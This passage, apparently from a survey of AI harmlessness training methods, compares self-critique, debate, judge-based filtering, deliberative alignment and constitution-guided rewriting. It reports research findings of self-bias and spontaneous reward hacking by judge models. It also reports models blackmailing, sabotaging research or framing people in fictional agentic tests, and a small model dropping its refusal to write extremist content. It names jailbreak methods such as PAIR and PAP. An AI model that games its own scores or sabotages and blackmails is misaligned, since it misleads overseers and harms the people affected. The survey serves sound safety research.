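On HarmBench, written principles made a much bigger difference than asking for another look. Self-critique also beat debate without memory, but that comparison is probably unfair. The rates for debate and self-revision average all three rounds, including the unrevised first answers. The self-critique rate can't include first answers in the same way, at least for group 2. If 44.4% of that group's first answers were unsafe, they alone would add 14.8 points to a three-round average, which is more than the entire reported rate of 8.3%.

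Debate with memory also had an advantage because LlamaGuard, the automatic classifier that scored the final results, had identified the unsafe answers from which another model wrote the lessons. The method's benefit may come as much from this outside check as from the debate.

Self-critique used fewer tokens per turn than debate, so the researchers also gave it extra revisions until the two used about the same total. With more revisions, self-critique often stopped improving or became erratic. Qwen3 8B needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate. For Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, the share of unsafe answers rose at some intermediate steps.

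A second revision can still be worthwhile when other models write the critiques. In a debate between three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1's share of unsafe answers fell from 28.3% to 6.9% after one revision and to 2.5% after two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 9.0% to 1.3% after the first revision and did not change after the second.

### Scores that rise when the text has not improved

A developer who relies on a model's own scores may not notice that revision has stopped working. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences, mark the errors and revise their translations for up to ten rounds. The script accepted a revision only if the model gave it a better score than the previous version. The researchers defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own text, $\hat{\theta}_i$, and the true score, $\theta_i$:

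$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. A graduate student's scores for 50 translations from Yoruba per model showed that GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 over ten rounds, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations did not measurably improve.

In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. Its first translation ended with "he added", the next with "he clarified" and the third with "he elaborated". GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score was −11 at both the beginning and the end. Revised translations did become more fluent by an automatic measure. A harmlessness revision could likewise seem better because its sentences are smoother, while still giving the same dangerous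 advice.

Some of this growing bias may come from random scoring errors rather than a preference for the model's own style. Every scorer makes such errors, and a script that keeps only higher-scoring revisions will tend to keep the ones that the scorer overrated.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in essay editing. One copy of a model, the judge, scored a college application essay and suggested changes, and another copy made them, for five rounds. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human readers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

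The judge's access to earlier rounds seems to have been the main problem. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the previous discussion, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The difference between the two also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the editor saw different amounts of the history. This suggests that an easy precaution for a harmlessness pipeline is to have the final check read only the user's prompt and the latest answer, without the critiques that led to it.

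Outside feedback can also improve the revisions themselves. When Xu and colleagues replaced self-feedback with error reports from a separate model, the translations improved over successive rounds. But that model had access to a correct translation, and most red-team prompts have no equivalent.

### Less useful and less safe answers

Small models seem more likely to get worse with repeated revision. On open-ended tasks in *From Harm to Help* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.72 to 48.20 as it refined its answers, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 66.64 to 68.40. The tasks weren't about safety, but the results show that further rounds can lower general quality in models of the size many replications use.

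Another round can make a response worse if the model rewrites parts that were already good. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) found that full rewrites often dropped correct elements of an earlier response, so Park had the model change only the faulty parts. Even then, only 11,686 of 30,000 final revisions scored higher than the first response. The others may have tied rather than got worse. Park trained only on the revisions that improved. If an answer is mostly sound, a developer could likewise ask the model to edit only the harmful passages.

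Refusing safe requests also makes a model less helpful. Asad and colleagues tested for this only in models with memory, using XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. When Mistral 7B had both the written lessons and fine-tuning on them, it fully answered 59.6% of the prompts, down from 73.6%. Llama 3.2 3B, with the same additions, rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test didn't vary the number of rounds, so it can't show whether repeated critique makes a model refuse more. A developer could find out by running XSTest through the revision loop and counting how many good answers turn into refusals at each round.

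Revision can also make an answer less safe. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which someone asks Qwen2.5-3B for a white nationalist's Twitter bio. The model refuses in the first round. In the second, it acknowledges that the person wants a specific response and writes the bio. A general instruction to improve an answer may lead a model to treat its refusal as the flaw to fix. Other answers in the same experiment went from harmful to safe.

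The CoSafe results suggest that self-critique can make answers less safe even with written safety principles. R1-Llama gave unsafe answers 5.5% of the time when it answered once and 13.1% of the time with self-critique. The rate also rose for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, but fell for the other three models. Most first answers to these prompts were already safe, so revision had few answers to fix and many it could make worse. LlamaGuard agreed with human labels only 87% of the time in a separate check, so the smaller differences could be classification errors, but R1-Llama's rate more than doubled.

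More rounds of debate did not reliably help either. In a simpler debate without a questioner, models with written memory gave unsafe answers 11.7% of the time over three rounds and 18.0% over four. Asad and colleagues call this a plateau, though the rate rose by more than half. Without memory, the rate was lowest with five rounds. They give no margin of error.

Some evidence supports repeated checking. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less and less often as the number of self-reflection steps rose from one to eight. But the model reflected while still writing its answer, so a later check could catch harm that hadn't been there before. A fourth revision of a finished answer doesn't have this advantage.

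### When to stop

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that Self-Refine, a widely copied method from 2023, can stop after a set number of rounds or when the feedback meets some condition. A fixed number is the simplest choice and makes the amount of computation predictable. But because every answer gets the same number of rounds, a limit of one leaves some harmful answers unrepaired, while a limit of four keeps rewriting answers that were fine after the first revision.

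A threshold directs the effort to answers that need it. In the counselling experiment, rounds 2 to 4 involved about 52 further revisions for every 100 conversations, instead of the 300 needed to revise them all each time. The weakness is that every new attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 10% of harmful answers, that its mistakes are independent, and that revision never removes the harm. The chance that a harmful answer passes at some point in five checks, one on the original and one after each of four revisions, is

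$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

An answer that passes only on the last attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. A developer could send these late passes to a second judge or leave them out of the training data.

A developer can end the loop when a critique finds no problems, which requires no numerical score. In Anthropic's grocery theft example, this rule would have ended the process at the second critique, before the model removed the legal warning. But the rule depends on how the developer words the critique request. When Kim and colleagues replaced their clinical judge with one that had general instructions about empathy and safety, it sent back only 0.39% of replies, compared with 32.67% for the clinical judge. With the general judge, nearly every first draft would have counted as finished. If the request instead presumes harm, the model may always find another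 fault and the loop may never stop. The rule therefore needs a critique request that asks whether the response is harmful without presuming that it is, and a maximum number of rounds.

Asad and colleagues tried a related rule in which a debate ended once every model had given a safe answer. The rule removed 1,686 of 3,600 responses. Unsafe answers rose from 16.0% to 17.8% when the researchers rebuilt the written memory without the lessons from the skipped rounds. A rewriting pipeline has no such memory, so it might lose even less by stopping early.

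Keeping the highest-scoring round stops a bad fourth revision from replacing a good first one, but only if the scores are right. Xu and colleagues' script already accepted only revisions that scored higher. Drawing fresh samples doesn't fix wrong scores if the model that wrote the samples also chooses between them. When LLaMA2 7B picked the best of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32. The most evasive round may also get the highest harmlessness score.

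A developer who has already generated several rounds could instead keep the earliest answer that passes a separate safety check. That answer has had the fewest chances to lose useful content or to pass the check by luck. The check can still miss harm, so it makes sense for people to read a sample of the answers that pass.

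## Later laboratory methods that put written rules in the prompt

A developer can also put the rules in the prompt before the model writes its first answer. A judge then discards the answers that break the rules, and the developer trains on the rest with the rules removed from the prompt. The resulting examples look much like those from Anthropic's critique and revision loop, each pairing a harmful question with an acceptable answer, but if the model follows the rules, there is no harmful draft to revise.

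### Rules chosen by topic

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known version, which was used in the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. The written reasoning of these models is called a chain of thought. OpenAI, like Anthropic, started with a helpful-only model. Each training prompt had a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category had its own written policy.

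OpenAI put the policy for the prompt's category in the system prompt, and the model wrote its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also saw the policy scored the results, and OpenAI discarded those with low scores. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers together, so the model had to learn to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same judge's scores as the reward.

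The biggest difference from Anthropic's loop is that the reasoning stays in the training data. OpenAI argues that Constitutional AI uses its rules only to produce training labels, so the model never learns the rules themselves. That is fair for the discarded critiques, but many of Anthropic's revisions gave reasons of their own, like the one that called hacking a neighbour's wifi an invasion of privacy. In OpenAI's main example, by contrast, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model decodes the question, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and then replies with a one-sentence refusal that gives the user none of its reasons.

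Choosing rules by category depends only on the question, so a script can do it before the model answers. The main risk is mislabeling. If a request for an ex-partner's address is put in the wrong category, the model answers under the wrong policy, and a judge given the same policy is unlikely to detect the error.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety data, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed.

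By August 2025, OpenAI had changed what it wanted the answers to look like. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* keeps the same way of producing data but replaces the choice between complying and refusing with three options. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without usable detail, or decline with a brief reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one model scores the final answer's safety, $s$, another scores its helpfulness, $h$, and the reward is their product:

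$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad 0 \le h, s \le 1$$

An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however detailed or useful it is. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe but still get little reward, because it lacks the explanation and good alternative that would make it count as helpful.

OpenAI tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On malicious prompts, an automatic grader scored the new model's helpfulness more than a point higher on a scale of 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal a 1 and safety education a 2. The new model also did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about wrongdoing, although its failures were generally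 less severe. Since OpenAI changed the three options and the reward together, the result doesn't show what effect the options would have on their own. They would still be easy to copy into a revision request, and none of Anthropic's sixteen revision requests serves the same purpose.

Neither account describes a critique or a rewrite. That doesn't establish that OpenAI's production data never goes through one.

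### Long rules and short rules with cases

The policies for a real product can be long, and a smaller model may not cope with them. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a long code of safety rules with a few simple rules and some example cases. They first put each in a model's prompt at inference time. They then used each to generate training answers for 500 harmful requests, removed the rules and fine-tuned on the results. When generating answers with the long code, they gave the model only the section for the request's category and filtered the answers with GPT-4o, as in OpenAI's method.

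The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for two models under two jailbreaks. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. In PAP, the request is worded misleadingly and persuasively.

| Setup | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought 8B, PAIR | Deepthought 8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Long rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
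| Short rules and cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| Training on plain refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Training on answers written under long rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Training on answers written under short rules and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

With the long rules in the prompt, Llama 3 became far easier to jailbreak, while Deepthought, a reasoning model, became safer. Jin and colleagues think Llama 3 focused on the listed hazards and missed others. The long rules also made every model less helpful on safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company, where that word alone may trigger a rule.

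Training with the rules removed avoided the damage to Llama 3, which fits OpenAI's design. However, the training answers came from one category's rules at a time, while the prompts contained the whole code, so the shorter text may partly explain the result.

Short rules with cases beat long rules in every column. Jin and colleagues credit the cases, but they also shortened the rules and didn't test short rules without cases. Training on plain refusals protected Deepthought better than any other training data, but made it much less helpful. Five hundred examples are very few for teaching a model to reason about policy, so OpenAI's much larger effort could easily have gone better.

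Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used more data, drawn from a set of about 41,000 prompts. They had separate reasoning models write the answers and used a safety classifier to remove harmful answers. The student models they trained, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that a student had failed on its first try, more than half of the sampled answers were safe.

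The unsafe answers also had activations closer to those of the student before training, which suggests that the old behavior persisted despite the new reasoning. Choosing the sample least like the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35%, depending on the test. Average scores fell by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, although the researchers call the loss in ability minimal.

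The choice of teacher model affected the results even after filtering. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. Very small teachers clearly made their students less capable, and reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher cut the scores of a 14-billion-parameter student roughly in half. A developer therefore has to test the trained model rather than judge the dataset by how many of its answers pass the filter.

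### Anthropic's rewrites under a long constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is a document of about 20,000 words, not sixteen pairs of instructions, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative account of how the constitution shapes individual training answers.

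Researchers were trying to fix a different kind of harm. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent with a goal and had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets and ran the tests again.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
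| Cases like the test, keeping only good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, written under added instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the rewrite of the prompts | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the rewrite of the responses | – | 19% |

The second row shows the risk of relying on a filter. The model was trained on about 10,000 examples, all showing an assistant declining to do something very similar to what the test offered, but it still did what the test offered 15% of the time. Filtering by preference model score worked even worse.

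For the third row, the team added a paragraph to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed it before training. In the best version, the team told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model declined to cheat in answers written with and without the paragraph. In one answer written with it, the model explained that changing performance data would falsify records and that it should raise its objection openly. In one written without it, the model wrote mostly about a rival system's failings before ruling out sabotage.

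The advice data differed even more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the grid's operators should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases while using about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. A developer who trains on red-team prompts could likewise include some tests that are very different from those prompts.

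### One rewrite that changed the trained model

The last row of the table is some of the strongest evidence that rewriting helps, because Kutasov and colleagues measured a trained model and not just the revised text. They had Claude draft each piece of advice with a relevant part of the constitution in its system prompt. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation and the relevant section, and rewrote the response to follow that section more closely. Training barely helped when they skipped this rewrite.

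Including the rules in the drafting prompt was not enough in this case. It was nearly enough for the cases like the test, where added instructions alone brought the rate down to 3%, but those cases used different instructions and about ten times as much data. The team also expects newer models to draft and rewrite in one step. The benefit of rewriting may therefore depend on how good the first draft is, which would give a developer with a small model more reason to keep the rewrite than Anthropic has.

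This method descends from the 2022 loop, but most of the parts have changed. The rewriter is a fresh instance that reads a relevant section of the constitution instead of a randomly drawn principle, and the team describes one pass instead of four. The team says Claude "reviews" the transcript but doesn't say whether it writes a critique first. Anthropic has applied the techniques in this work to its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, but hasn't said how much of this data those models received.

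Anthropic also rewrites text other than chat answers. It trained models on invented articles and stories about the constitution, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A new model instance edited each document before training. Anthropic warned the instance that refusing to engage is often the worse choice, advice that would have been useful in the 2022 revision requests.

### Whether a revision should give its reasons

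Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. They had turned off Claude's private reasoning in these datasets, so the explanations were in the text a user would read. If they are right, discarding the critique removes an explanation the model could have learned from, unless the revision repeats it.

For the wifi question, "I can't help with that" would pass any filter for harm. A revision that also mentions the neighbour's right to privacy and suggests asking to share the connection gives the model a reason it might apply to a request for someone's email password. To get such revisions, the revision request could tell the model to state briefly who could be hurt, then offer a lawful way to get what the person needs.

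The evidence for that wording is indirect. The added paragraph changed both the values expressed in the answers and how fully the answers were explained, and the final rewrite could improve any part of the response. Training on the same answers with the explanations removed would be a cleaner test. The experiments also tested how an agent acts in a dilemma, and they used a much more capable model than most replications do. Giving reasons can also turn into lecturing, as Anthropic found in 2022, so it is safer to request one specific sentence than a discussion of ethics.

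### A whole constitution in the system prompt

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave the teacher model all its rules at once, which was practical because each constitution had only about ten statements. They wrote the statements in the first person. A constitution for a humorous assistant, for example, includes "I am not afraid to gently tease". The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, a smaller model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the same prompts without it. They then used DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The method as described has no critique or revision.

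After DPO, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both. In one reflection, a relaxed version of Llama listed "eight guiding principles" it had supposedly adopted. The training data thus included the rules again, restated in the student's own words, somewhat as OpenAI's training data includes its policies restated in a chain of thought.

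The method changed how models refuse. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B said only that it couldn't help, while a version trained to care about human flourishing offered to discuss legitimate medical uses and legal alternatives. The three student models also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. However, these results measure character, and the same pipeline also produced a saboteur when given a constitution that described one.

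A drawback of these pairs for harmlessness training is that the preferred answer comes from a stronger model. It may be better in ways unrelated to the constitution, and DPO also trains the model toward those improvements. A first draft and its revision are closer in style and ability, so the removal of harm makes up more of the difference between them.

### Full rules, selected rules and sampled principles

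The methods differ in which rules the model reads and in what happens to its draft.

| Method | Rules in view | Treatment of drafts | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loop of 2022 | One random pair per round, after the first draft | The model critiques and rewrites four times | How models trained on fewer rounds scored |
| OpenAI | The policy for the prompt's category | A judge filters them | Whether production data also goes through a rewrite |
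| Kutasov and colleagues, advice data | A relevant section of the constitution | A new instance rewrites them once | Whether a critique comes first, and how much data production models get |
| Maiya and colleagues | The whole constitution | The account mentions no critique or rewrite | Little, since the code and data are public |

The arguments for showing a model more of the rules are better coverage and consistency. A model that sees every rule doesn't depend on the relevant one being drawn at random. It can also weigh one rule against another, which might have kept the legal warning in Anthropic's grocery example. Longer rules can also make finer distinctions. OpenAI's revised policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions that would help someone steal a car. An instruction to "remove all harmful content" leaves that distinction to the model.

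Longer rules require more compute as well as more attention. Showing a 20,000-word constitution once for each of Anthropic's 182,831 red-team prompts would mean processing about 3.7 billion words of rules, although software can reuse much of that work when every prompt begins with the same text. The results for Llama 3 suggest that a small model may also follow a long code badly. With a single principle, the model has only one thing to check, and a person reading the revision can easily see whether it did.

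The other argument for sampling principles is that it adds variety, but Kutasov and colleagues varied the questions instead of the standard. Their model listed principles from the constitution, invented several kinds of prompt for each, and wrote scenarios to test them. Each answer then had to follow the section relevant to its scenario. A developer with a small model could do the same on a modest scale by writing a short policy for each topic, adding one or two cases to show its limits, and rewriting each answer once under that policy before the filter.
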